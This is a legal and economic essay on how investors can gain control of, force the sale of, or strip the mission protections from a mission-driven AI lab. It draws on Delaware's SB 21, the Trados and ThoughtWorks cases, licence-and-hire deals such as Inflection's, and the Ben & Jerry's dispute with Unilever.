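In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the law on controllers through a statute known as SB 21. As Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) sets out, an investor is now a controlling stockholder if it

- has a majority of the votes in director elections,
- has the power to elect a majority of the board by contract or some other means, or
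- has at least one third of the votes and enough managerial authority to give it equivalent power.

This could have changed the result in a case like Basho. Series C has 20% of the imaginary lab's votes, so it would fall below the one-third threshold for control even if it vetoed an outsider's offer and then pushed through its own. *Influence Without Control* (2026) argues that the statute lets investors plan around control in advance, rather than leaving judges to decide it afterwards. Series C's preferred director would still owe duties as a director, as Davenport did.

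It is less clear whether the older case law still applies alongside the statute. Some law professors argue that SB 21 defines controllers only for its own purposes and leaves the earlier test in place for everyone else. The Harvard forum article calls this "jaw-dropping". If the professors are right, an investor holding less than one third could still face a claim like the one against Georgetown.

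The definition also leaves a gap for control by contract, because it is based mainly on the power to elect directors. As *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) points out, Section 122(18) lets a company give an investor wide authority over its business by contract. A rescue investor with less than a third of the votes and no power to choose most of the board could therefore hold many contractual vetoes over a lab's decisions and remain outside the definition.

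SB 21 also makes it easier for a genuine controller to protect a deal. The statute has two safeguards, approval by a committee of disinterested directors and a vote of disinterested stockholders. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, only transactions that take a company private need both. Other deals, including most rescue financings, need only one.

The Delaware Supreme Court has since upheld SB 21 against a constitutional challenge in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. JD Supra's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court* notes that the law also covers earlier deals, unless a case was already in court by February 17, 2025. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) describes a later ruling in which Vice Chancellor Lori Will broadly interpreted the statute's presumption that certain directors of listed companies are independent. Under that interpretation, plaintiffs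 need unusually strong facts to challenge those directors' independence.

The outsider in the lab example has no shares until closing, so its first deal falls outside these rules. Afterwards it holds about half the votes. If it also acquires managerial authority, it becomes a controlling stockholder, and a second rescue on its own terms would face entire fairness review unless a committee of disinterested directors or a vote of disinterested stockholders approved it. Mission directors with no financial stake would be natural members of that committee. If the investor removed them in the first rescue, it would have to find other disinterested directors or rely on disinterested stockholders to approve the second.

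## How investors can bring about a sale

The imaginary lab's Series C investors would collect their full $1 billion from any sale between $1.2 billion and $5 billion, but a liquidation preference doesn't entitle them to demand a sale. They have four main ways to bring one about.

| Route | Who must agree | What can stop it | Can mission directors block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board vote to sell | Most directors, most of the votes, and any class with a veto | A missing approval, or occasionally a lawsuit | Yes, if they are a majority |
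| Drag-along right | The groups that the contract names | A missing approval, or holders who never signed | Only if the deal needs board approval |
| Redemption right | The investors who hold it | Too little cash that the company can lawfully pay out | No, but they help decide how much the company can afford |
| Refusal to fund anything else | Nobody | Money from another source | No |

### A board majority that votes to sell

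To sell a Delaware company by merger, the directors must approve the agreement, and then stockholders with a majority of all outstanding votes must approve it. The preferred holders usually have a veto as well. At the lab, the chief executive and the preferred director could not approve a $2 billion sale without at least one mission director. The founders and employees could also vote the sale down with their 60%, at least until the $10 round cut them to 30%.

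Relying on California law to require a separate vote of the common stock is a weak defence against a sale. The NVCA warns that California may require this vote when a Delaware company has most of its stockholders and business there, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005) that California cannot set voting rules for a Delaware company.

#### The sale of Trados

Trados, which made software for translators, raised venture capital in 2000 hoping to go public, but never did. By 2004 its investors had chosen five of its seven directors. Revenue had grown by about 25% in each of the previous two years, but Sequoia, one of the investors, considered that too slow. Its partner on the board had told colleagues at the firm that Sequoia's stake in Trados was too small to produce a meaningful return.

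In April 2004 the board dismissed the chief executive and began looking for a buyer. SDL, a British translation company, offered $40 million that summer. The board rejected the offer and hired a new chief executive, Joseph Campbell, who had just sold another software company. In September he asked the investors for more money, and they all declined. He arranged a $4 million loan instead, and the company finished the year with a record quarterly profit of $1.1 million.

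In February 2005, Campbell presented a plan for Trados to stay independent. By his account, the board discussed it for fifteen minutes. The directors then authorised him to ask SDL for $60 million, and SDL agreed.

| | What each group received | What it would have received without the management plan |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, under the plan | $7.8 million | $0 |
| Preferred holders | $52.2 million | $57.9 million |
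| Common holders | $0 | $2.1 million |

The management plan explains much of this. At a sale price of $60 million, the managers' own stock and options would have been worth little, so the board had promised them 13% of the price, paid ahead of everyone else. The plan also reduced each manager's payment by whatever that manager received as a stockholder. Managers therefore had no reason to hold out for more than $66.5 million, the price above which common stock would have been worth something. To fund the plan, the common holders gave up everything they would otherwise have received, and the preferred holders gave up about 10%.

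Campbell's share was $2.34 million, nearly ten times his annual salary. Jochen Hummel, a founder and director with about 12% of the votes, complained about the conditions attached to his payment, and his share of the plan rose from 12% to 14% shortly before the vote. The sale needed half of all votes. The holders management was counting on had 55.4% with Hummel and 43.5% without him, though other preferred stockholders might have made up the difference. Microsoft, a large common stockholder, abstained.

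Marc Christen, who owned about 5% of the common stock, sued. In *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation*, Laster (2013) reviewed the seven directors individually and found that six had conflicts. Two were managers who stood to gain from the plan, and three represented funds with preferences to collect. The sixth had long-standing business ties to Sequoia and owned preferred stock himself. The directors therefore had to prove that the sale was entirely fair.

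The directors' process was poor. They pursued a sale because it suited the investors, and they never considered the common holders' interests separately. They appointed no independent committee, commissioned no outside fairness opinion, and gave the common holders no separate vote. One director testified before the trial that the difference between common and preferred stock had only really come up because of the lawsuit.

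The defendants won because the price was fair. Their expert used Campbell's optimistic projections and valued an independent Trados at $51.9 million. That was less than the preferred holders' claim, which was growing because of an 8% cumulative dividend. Christen's expert arrived at $75.6 million, but only after changing the weights on his three methods when corrections lowered his first estimate. Laster found that the common stock had no value before the sale, so its holders lost nothing.

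An average value of $51.9 million does not quite prove that the common stock was worthless. Common stock pays out only in good outcomes, so it can be worth something even if the average outcome leaves nothing for it. Laster answered that Trados had no realistic chance of growing fast enough to outpace the preferences. That judgement would be much harder to make about an AI lab whose value might rise tenfold or vanish than about a slow-growing software company like Trados.

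At trial, several directors said they had acted for all of the company's "stakeholders". Laster noticed that the interests they mentioned tended to match their own. He explained that directors of an ordinary corporation should try to increase the company's value for its common stockholders, and should consider other groups' interests only as a means to that end. The directors of a PBC must weigh some of those other interests for their own sake, so mission directors would have a firmer legal basis to reject an offer like SDL's.

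#### Paying people to agree

Payments like the ones at Trados are common. In 45% of the Silicon Valley start-up sales that Broughman and Fried studied in *Carrots and Sticks* (2013), investors paid founders, managers or other common holders to cooperate. These payments averaged 9% of the sale price. Investors seldom used open coercion. Broughman and Fried's earlier paper, *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms* (2010), covers 50 sales and reports that investors sometimes let common holders receive money before the preferences had been paid in full. The amounts were usually small, and investors made these concessions more often when the common holders had more power to obstruct the sale.

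Paying the right person to support a sale can cost investors much less than they gain from it. If the lab's chief executive owned 5 million common shares, they would receive $62.5 million from a $2 billion sale, compared with an average of $125 million from waiting a year, under the odds in the earlier example. A $70 million bonus would therefore be enough to make the chief executive prefer the sale. If Series C paid the whole bonus, it would still keep $930 million, compared with an average of $667 million from waiting.

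Mission directors who own no stock are harder to win over this way, as long as the board keeps them out of any bonus plan.

### Drag-along rights

Laster noted that Trados's investors had no drag-along right, and he declined to say whether one would have changed his analysis. In *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc.* (2010), he had called such rights quite common and described them as a way for a preferred holder to sell a whole company without involving the board.

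Whether the board is involved depends on the wording and on the form of the sale. A typical clause lists the approvals that trigger it, often from the board, a set proportion of the preferred stock, and sometimes a majority of the common stock held by current employees. Once those groups have approved a sale, everyone else who signed must vote for it, or sell their shares on the agreed terms. They usually also give up *appraisal*, the right to have a court decide what their shares were worth. (The whole agreement normally ends when the company lists.)

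A merger needs the board's approval whatever the contract says. A buyer can avoid needing that approval by purchasing the shares directly from the stockholders. If the drag-along clause also does not require board approval, the directors may have no vote on the sale.

Suppose the lab's clause requires only a majority of the preferred stock and a majority of all votes. After the $10 round, and without any anti-dilution adjustment, the new investor has 71% of the preferred votes and exactly half of all votes, so with help from any other investor, it could make the founders and employees sell their shares.

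A sale that investors force under a shareholder agreement might not give the buyer control of the lab. If the trust that elects the mission directors never signed the agreement, the buyer could own every ordinary share while mission directors still held a majority of the board. Those directors could refuse to merge the lab into the buyer's business or to transfer its models, and few buyers would pay full price for such a company. If the trust had signed, it might have to sell its special shares too, so a mission body should insist on an exemption before signing.

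Some investors negotiate an even stronger right, an option to buy the company themselves. Laster cites *Hokanson v. Petty* (2008), in which a Delaware court rejected a claim that directors had breached their duties in a merger carried out under such an option. A cloud provider that invested in an AI lab might well want this option.

#### Giving up the right to sue

Stockholders who think a forced sale was unfair can ask for appraisal or sue the people who arranged it. Investors have tried to prevent both by contract, and have had more success preventing appraisal.

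The private equity firm Carlyle, the majority owner of Authentix, sold the company in 2017, and the preferred holders' claims left little or nothing for common stock. Some minority holders asked for appraisal, although they had signed an agreement years earlier not to do so in a sale of this kind. In *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court enforced the agreement, over one dissent. Because these holders were sophisticated investors who had their own lawyers and had received something in exchange, the ruling is weaker authority against an employee who signed a standard form to exercise stock options.

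The same holders then sued Carlyle, alleging that it had rushed the sale so that it could wind up the fund that owned the shares. In 2022 the Court of Chancery let the case go ahead because a promise not to seek appraisal did not clearly waive claims for breach of duty.

Drafters responded with clauses that did waive them. In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), two venture firms had backed Fugue, a cloud security company. They declined to join a recapitalisation that wiped out most of their rights, but signed an agreement that included a drag-along right and a promise not to sue over a sale that met the drag-along's conditions. Soon afterwards, a potential buyer approached Fugue. According to the complaint, insiders then issued themselves more stock at the low recapitalisation price before selling the company for about $120 million.

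Laster, who also heard this case, held that such a promise can be valid. It must be narrow enough that the signatories know what kind of deal they are agreeing not to challenge, and reasonable in the circumstances, including how sophisticated the signatories were. But no contract can protect people who intentionally harm the company's stockholders. The venture firms had alleged bad faith, so their case could proceed.

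Anyone who signed may therefore be unable to challenge a sale that is unfair but honest. Mission bodies that own shares should read these promises as carefully as the drag-along clause itself, because a trust that keeps its shares out of the sale but gives up its right to sue is only partly protected.

### Redemption rights

A *redemption right* lets investors make the company buy back their shares after an agreed date. A company that cannot pay may have to find a buyer. Under the optional clause in the NVCA's template, a set proportion of investors can demand redemption at the original price or the current fair value, whichever is higher.

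This right is now rare in American venture deals, but Morrison Foerster notes exceptions for life-science companies, special situations, and investors from outside traditional venture capital, such as large corporations and private equity funds. That last exception matters here, because some of the biggest investors in AI labs are large technology companies. (In mainland China, redemption rights are customary, and founders of companies with a Chinese parent often share liability for the payment.)

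#### ThoughtWorks

SV Investment Partners and its affiliates put $26.6 million into ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy, in April 2000, a few weeks after the technology market peaked. Both sides expected the company to go public within a year or two. In case it didn't, the investors obtained the right to require the company to redeem their stock after five years.

By 2005 ThoughtWorks owed its investors about $43 million. Its bankers approached 45 lenders, and the largest loan offered was $20 million. The company offered the investors $12.8 million for all of their stock, and they rejected it. From 2006 its board met every quarter with legal and financial advisers to work out how much stock it could afford to redeem. Over sixteen quarters it approved redemptions worth $4.1 million. Meanwhile a 9% compounding dividend raised the amount owed to $66.9 million.

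Under its charter, ThoughtWorks would pay out of "funds legally available". The investors argued that this meant *surplus*, the amount by which a company's net assets exceed the par value of its stock. Their expert estimated the surplus at between $68 million and $137 million, so they asked for a judgment for the full sum.

Laster ruled against the investors. He read the phrase to mean cash that a company has or can readily obtain, and can lawfully pay out without becoming insolvent. ThoughtWorks was worth a good deal on paper, but its main asset was its staff, and nobody would lend much against them. When it sought funding again in 2009, it approached seventy potential funders and received one offer. The investors refused that offer, which would have provided about $23 million for redemptions in exchange for all their stock.

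The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in an opinion by Justice Ridgely (2011). According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc.* (2012), the court did not decide whether the phrase means surplus, because the investors had failed to prove their case even on their own definition.

An AI lab in trouble would resemble ThoughtWorks in some ways, since much of its value also lies in its staff. The lab's mission directors, as a majority of the board, would decide how much it could afford to pay. Laster said courts will not replace the board's figure with their own unless the directors acted in bad faith, relied on unreliable methods or data, or reached a figure so far off that it amounted to fraud.

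The mission directors could not simply keep the money because they had a better use for it, however. Laster contrasted ThoughtWorks with a New Jersey company whose directors had spent more than the redemption would have cost on expansion, and which a court had ordered to take steps to pay. A lab that received a redemption demand and went on buying chips might look more like the New Jersey company. (California has its own limits on payouts, which may stop some Delaware companies based there from making a redemption that Delaware would allow.)

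Investors know that the right tends to fail when they most want it, so some negotiate a penalty. In an example from the NVCA that Laster quotes, the unpaid amount becomes a one-year loan, and the preferred holders elect a majority of the board until the company has paid it. That majority could then vote to sell the company, subject to the Trados rules. Such a clause would contradict a trust's right to elect a majority of the directors. If a lab's charter contained both, a court would have to decide which prevailed, and the mission body would do better to settle that when the charter is drafted.

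### Refusing to fund anything else

Investors need no special right to refuse to invest more. Laster wrote that Trados's investors had no obligation to put in more money, and that in practice no outside venture firm would have invested unless they did too.

Refusing to provide more money is the simplest of the four routes, and mission directors can do least about it. They can vote against every offer to buy the lab but cannot make anyone fund it. If the lab stops paying its debts, its creditors can push it into bankruptcy, where a judge can approve a sale of its models over stockholders' objections. The buyer would have no obligation to carry on the mission.

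The obvious defence is to find another source of money, which need not be large. Trados's $4 million loan kept it going long enough to return to profit, and it had more than $5 million in cash the following spring, but the board still sold it. A board that wanted to stay independent might have used the extra time better, which suggests that a loan or an advance payment from a customer would help a lab with a mission majority more than the loan helped Trados. An AI lab uses cash much faster, though, so it would need to arrange the money well before its investors lost patience.

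### Licence-and-hire deals

A larger company can take over most of what makes a lab valuable without buying the lab. In a *licence-and-hire deal* (sometimes called a reverse acquihire), the company hires the founders and many of the researchers and pays the lab for a licence to its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the lab can still use the technology. The lab continues to exist, often with new leaders and a different business, and passes some or all of the fee on to its investors.

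The buyer gets the people quickly without taking on most of the lab's debts and legal problems. It may also hope to attract less attention from competition regulators.

#### Inflection and Microsoft

Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, was a PBC. It had raised about $1.5 billion, most of it in a 2023 round that valued it at $4 billion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection, and the third founder, Reid Hoffman, sat on Microsoft's board.

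According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million. Roughly $620 million was for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, and the rest was for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. Inflection's earliest investors would reportedly receive 1.5 times what they had invested and later ones 1.1 times, and both groups would keep their shares.

These figures are inconsistent if the multiples applied to every investor, since paying them on all $1.5 billion would have cost nearly $1.8 billion. Part of the 2023 round was reportedly cloud credits instead of cash, and some investors may have had separate arrangements. The reported multiples are therefore better evidence of what certain venture funds received than of how the whole company fared.

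Inflection remained a PBC, still bound by its public benefit duty, and turned to selling AI tools to businesses. Suleyman and his colleagues went to Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, to work on consumer products much like the one they had been building.

#### Windsurf and Groq

Two deals in 2025 followed a similar pattern at much higher prices. In July, Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, and to hire its chief executive and around 40 others. Investors reportedly received about half, roughly five times the $243 million Windsurf had raised. Much of the rest went to the people Google hired. More than 200 employees stayed behind, and some of the newer ones at first expected to receive nothing. Within days, Cognition, a rival, bought the rest of the company and promised that every employee would share in the proceeds.

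In December, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and other leaders. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. Stockholders would reportedly be paid in stages, as though Nvidia had bought the company at that price, and most of Groq's staff would move to Nvidia.

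| | Inflection (2024) | Windsurf (2025) | Groq (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Microsoft | Google | Nvidia |
| Reported price | $650 million | $2.4 billion | $20 billion |
| Last valuation | $4 billion | $1.25 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Price as a share of last valuation | 16% | 192% | 290% |

Only Inflection's deal resembled a down round. At Windsurf and Groq, there was enough money for the buyers to satisfy both investors and key staff. At Inflection, the fee was a small fraction of the last valuation, and the reported payments seem to have been a settlement to keep investors from objecting.

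#### Preferences, vetoes and the mission body

Because the licence is non-exclusive, a licence-and-hire deal does not trigger liquidation preferences on a literal reading of the NVCA's template. An investor could argue that the parts of the deal together amount to a disguised sale, but Delaware courts generally limit preferred stockholders to the rights stated in the charter, as in the Juniper case.

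Late investors can receive much more if a licensing deal counts as a liquidation. Suppose a technology company pays the imaginary lab $2 billion for a licence and hires its researchers. If the lab distributed the money as a dividend, shared equally among all 100 million shares, Series C would receive $400 million. If the deal counted as a liquidation, Series C would receive $1 billion. The founders and employees would get $1.2 billion from the dividend but only $750 million from the liquidation, so they would have good reason to prefer a licence.

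Series C still has some leverage, because protective provisions usually cover dividends and share buybacks. It could allow the licence and then block the lab from distributing the money except on Series C's terms. If its preferred director must approve licences of important technology, it could stop the deal before the licence is granted. This leverage may be why investors in these deals seem to do reasonably well even though the charter doesn't promise them anything. Any payout must also come from legally available funds, as at ThoughtWorks.

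The mission body is in a weaker position. A trust's class vote protects the rights attached to its special shares, and a licence does not change those rights. The trust would still elect most of the board, but the company would no longer have its researchers. The mission directors can vote against the licence, denying the buyer the models and protection from a trade secrets lawsuit. But California, where many AI labs are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the buyer can still hire any researchers who want to leave. The lab would then lose them without receiving a fee.

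Regulators' decisions on these deals have depended less on legal form than charter provisions do. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger under its rules, although it cleared the deal. A lab's charter could also cover such deals by requiring the trust's consent before the lab licenses its most capable models to anyone who is also hiring a large part of its research staff. The trust would then have some control over who gets the models, but still no control over the researchers who know how to build the next ones.

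## Legal protections for a company's mission and how they can be removed

A charter term that requires a trust's consent before a lab licenses its best models works only while it stays in the charter. Every protection for a mission can be removed through some procedure, and its strength depends on who must agree to the removal. The table lists protections from weakest to strongest, assuming Delaware's default rules.

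| Protection | Who can remove it | Who can sue to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose stated in the charter | The board and a majority of all votes | Stockholders, with little chance of success |
| PBC status | The board and a majority of all votes | Holders of 2% of the shares, or less at a listed company |
| A special share that elects directors | The board, a majority of all votes and the share's holder, though a merger may bypass the holder | The share's holder |
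| A mission body's veto over charter changes, mergers and sales | The board, a majority of all votes and the mission body | The mission body |
| A nonprofit parent | The nonprofit's own directors, if the state attorney general does not object | The attorney general and the nonprofit's directors |

### A stated purpose

Managers can change a mission statement on the company's website whenever they like, but changing a purpose written into the charter requires approval from the board and stockholders. Customers and the public still can't sue to enforce the charter purpose, and courts rarely second-guess directors who put profit first.

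In 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of American chief executives, endorsed the idea that companies should serve employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review note, points out that many companies have since retreated from their environmental and social commitments after a political backlash.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, moved away from its social mission without a stockholder vote. When it went public in 2015, it held a "B Corp" certificate, a private label from the nonprofit B Lab. To keep the label, it had to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). In 2017 a hedge fund with about 2% of the stock publicly attacked Etsy's spending, and other investors bought stakes. The board replaced the chief executive that May, and the company cut more than a fifth of its jobs. In November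 it announced that it would let the certificate lapse instead of converting to a PBC. Its share price roughly doubled between May and the end of the year.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status would have given Etsy's directors a better legal defence for their spending, but stockholders could still have voted them out.

### What PBC status requires

The rules take up only a few pages of Delaware's corporation law, under the heading *Public Benefit Corporations*. Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Section 365 requires directors to balance that benefit against stockholders' returns and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Fried and Reiter note that directors could give stockholders' returns a third of the weight or only a fifth, and that no Delaware court has explained how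 to weigh these interests.

The duty is also very hard to enforce. A balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. If an unconflicted director fails the test, a standard charter clause can rule out damages.

The people whom the mission should benefit cannot sue, because section 365 gives directors no duty to them. Under section 367, only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares between them. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. In the imaginary lab, 2% of the shares would cost $100 million at Series C's price. In a listed company worth $1 trillion, $2 million buys 0.0002% of the stock, so a few stockholders who care about the mission could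 afford to bring a case. (Stockholders who think the board has given up too much profit could bring one just as easily.)

Section 366 requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the standards for measuring this, and the company doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

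In practice, public benefit corporation (PBC) status protects whichever directors are in office. A board majority committed to the mission can refuse a lucrative sale with less fear of a lawsuit, but a board that investors control has the same protection when it favours investors. Some scholars consider the form nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already gives directors of ordinary corporations much of the same freedom.

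### How a company leaves PBC status

A company stops being a public benefit corporation (PBC) by amending its charter. Until 2020, Delaware required approval from two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote. The ordinary majority rule for charter amendments now applies. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), a copy of the statute's contents page, lists a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, which no longer appears in Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020).

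The reform made PBC status easier to adopt and to drop. It also ended the right of stockholders who opposed a conversion to ask a court to value their shares, which the Delaware General Assembly had included when it created the form.

The lower threshold would matter if the imaginary lab raised only $400 million at $10 a share. Ignoring anti-dilution adjustments, investors would then hold 57% of the votes. If the board proposed ending PBC status, they could approve it without any founder or employee votes, which they could not have done under the old rule. After the full $1 billion round, they would hold 70% and could meet either threshold. A lab can guard against this by writing a higher threshold into its charter.

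Elon Musk's company xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, and quietly dropped the status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly betraying its mission. The press did not notice the change for more than a year, until CNBC reported it from state records in August 2025. xAI had no separate mission body whose consent it needed. There is no public evidence that investors asked for the change, and xAI was not desperate for money, since it announced a $6 billion funding round later in May 2024.

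### Special shares and vetoes

A class vote strengthens a special share that elects directors, and an express veto over mergers and sales closes the gap that the Juniper case exposed. A mission body can go to court to defend either right, however little stock it owns.

The mission body itself is then the weak point, because its members can agree to surrender its rights or fail to use them. If the body is a *purpose trust*, which pursues a stated aim instead of benefiting particular people, it has no beneficiary who can sue negligent trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that the trust's creator must name someone who can enforce its terms, or a court will. At Anthropic, according to its legal advisers, the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. Those stockholders have good reason to sue trustees who cost them money, but not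 trustees who let the company take profitable risks.

### Nonprofit parents and attorneys general

A nonprofit parent has no stockholders, so investors cannot vote out its directors, who usually choose their own successors. The directors can agree to give up control of the company, but a charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general can challenge a deal that violates this requirement. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used this power in 2025 to insist that OpenAI's nonprofit keep control of its business.

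This protection depends heavily on the attorney general, because usually only the attorney general and the nonprofit's own directors can sue when directors breach their duties. Delaware does not let donors sue. The law professor Roberto Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter cite, has warned that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly. They are also politicians or political appointees, and a large lab may be an important employer in their state.

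Foundations and charitable trusts control some successful listed companies, such as the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter argue that these are poor precedents for an AI lab. Hershey's profits support a school, and Novo Nordisk's pay for medical research and other good causes, so both missions depend on the company making money, while an AI lab's mission may require it to turn money down.

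### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company, had a mission board that its owner could not easily remove. By 1999 the ice cream company's share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to share power with an independent board.

Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could have one of their number removed. Fried and Reiter set out how the agreements divided the company's powers:

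| Independent board | Unilever |
|---|---|
| Main responsibility for the social mission | Finance and operations |
| Could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the brand in ways that harmed its integrity | Chose the chief executive, after consulting board members, and so indirectly controlled the staff |
| Allocated charitable donations | Held every power that the agreements did not give the board |

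The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. The board says its objections stopped the chief executive from closing a Vermont factory in 2008.

The board and Unilever split publicly in July 2021 over sales of Ben & Jerry's in the territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in those territories. The board wanted those sales to end, but Israeli law did not let him refuse customers because of where they lived. Ben & Jerry's therefore announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had chosen, had a line added to the announcement saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board objected but could not remove the line because it did not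 control the website.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotts of Israel. New York's main state pension fund alone held $111 million of the stock. Zinger, whose licence the board had tried to let expire, also sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him the permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names, so he no longer needed a licence.

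The board sued in July, after the transfer had closed. The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable harm and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. A federal judge still refused one in August because the board had not shown that kind of harm. The two sides settled in December, so no court decided whether Unilever had broken the agreement. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The board sued again in 2024, claiming that Unilever had not kept those promises.

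Unilever bypassed the board without removing any directors. The agreements let the board stop the chief executive from licensing the brand, but Unilever made the transfer itself. A trust that could veto a lab's model releases would have the same problem if a parent company owned the models.

In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign the parent's code of conduct, leaving only the parent's two appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the bylaw changes.

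Before the separation, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) compared Ben & Jerry's with OpenAI and the classified-advertising site Craigslist. It found that control of board seats had protected a social mission far better than contractual promises had, and that general vetoes and mission statements had offered little practical protection. The board seats at Ben & Jerry's lasted 25 years, but if the bylaw changes were lawful, the new parent needed only a term limit and a code of conduct to empty them. A mission body should therefore have a veto over changes to the bylaws as well as the charter.

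### Do mission bodies do too little or too much?

Most critics expect the bodies that protect a company's mission to yield to financial pressure. After OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman in 2023, Tallarita argued that AI labs need so much investment that even creative governance will struggle to restrain the profit motive. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his conclusion that good governance can help for a while, but only governments can regulate catastrophic risks in the long run.

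The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this kind of decline *amoral drift*. Their theory concerns listed companies with many small stockholders. Suppose a buyer offers $5 a share above the market price because it plans to drop a costly social commitment. A stockholder with 100 shares would gain $500 by selling. She would pay $2,000 to save the commitment, but if her shares have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome, holding out is worth just $2 to her. She sells, and so do others like her. Directors who see this coming may drop the commitment themselves to keep the share price up and deter the buyer.

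Because a private lab has few small stockholders, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* focuses on pressure from employees and suppliers who own equity, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Start-ups short of cash pay them partly in stock, so scarce capital still contributes to this pressure. These holders want profits as much as investors do, and they can cripple the lab by leaving or by cutting off its computing power.

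In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares. One such sale closed three months later at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The note's account of the employees' motives is admittedly speculative, and loyalty to Altman may explain some of what they did. Still, that account is a good reason to doubt that the imaginary lab's founders and employees would use their 60% of the votes to defend its mission.

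One remedy the note considers is *FLY paper* (flexible low-yield paper), debt that pays little interest but converts into stock if the founders abandon the mission. Anyone who pushed the company away from its mission would then dilute their own shares. Lenders who will accept a low return are hard to find, especially for a lab that needs billions of dollars.

Fried and Reiter agree that mission bodies may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. Investors cannot dismiss a mission body's members, and nobody can tie the members' pay to results because there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity. A mission body may therefore both harm investors and set back its own mission. Fried and Reiter think this happened at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI in 2023. They favour a *kill switch*, which would let a large supermajority of investors end the mission body.

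The evidence suggests that Ben & Jerry's board harmed Unilever's investors, but the harm is hard to measure. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months. But Unilever also published disappointing results that July, as rising commodity prices squeezed its margins, so the Ben & Jerry's dispute explains only part of the fall. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

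The argument that these boards defeated their own missions is weaker. Ben & Jerry's directors failed because Unilever controlled the assets, and OpenAI's failed because the staff could leave. With more power, both boards might have got what they wanted, at a higher cost to investors. The two cases are evidence that mission bodies tend to lose open fights, but weaker evidence that they would serve their missions better with less power.

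### Kill switches when money is short

A kill switch could influence mission directors even if investors never use it. Fried and Reiter expect the directors to avoid extreme decisions for fear of losing their seats. They also think investors would be reluctant to use the switch if humanity were really in danger, partly because they would face public criticism. Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that Anthropic's version had not yet been tested.

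The main objection is that investors can use a kill switch most easily when the lab is short of money, which is also when they have the strongest motive to use it. Suppose ending the imaginary lab's mission body takes either 75% or 85% of all stockholder votes. The table shows how much of the founders' and employees' stock a united group of investors would need on its side to reach each threshold, before and after the $1 billion round at $10 a share, with the usual weighted average adjustment.

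| Votes needed | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% of common stock | 11% of common stock |
| 85% | 75% of common stock | 47% of common stock |

With a 75% threshold, investors would need the support of 35 million common shares before the round but only 6.7 million afterwards. A few senior employees might hold that many, and their stock has just lost 80% of its value. The mission directors can see this too, so they may concede a good deal before anyone calls a vote.

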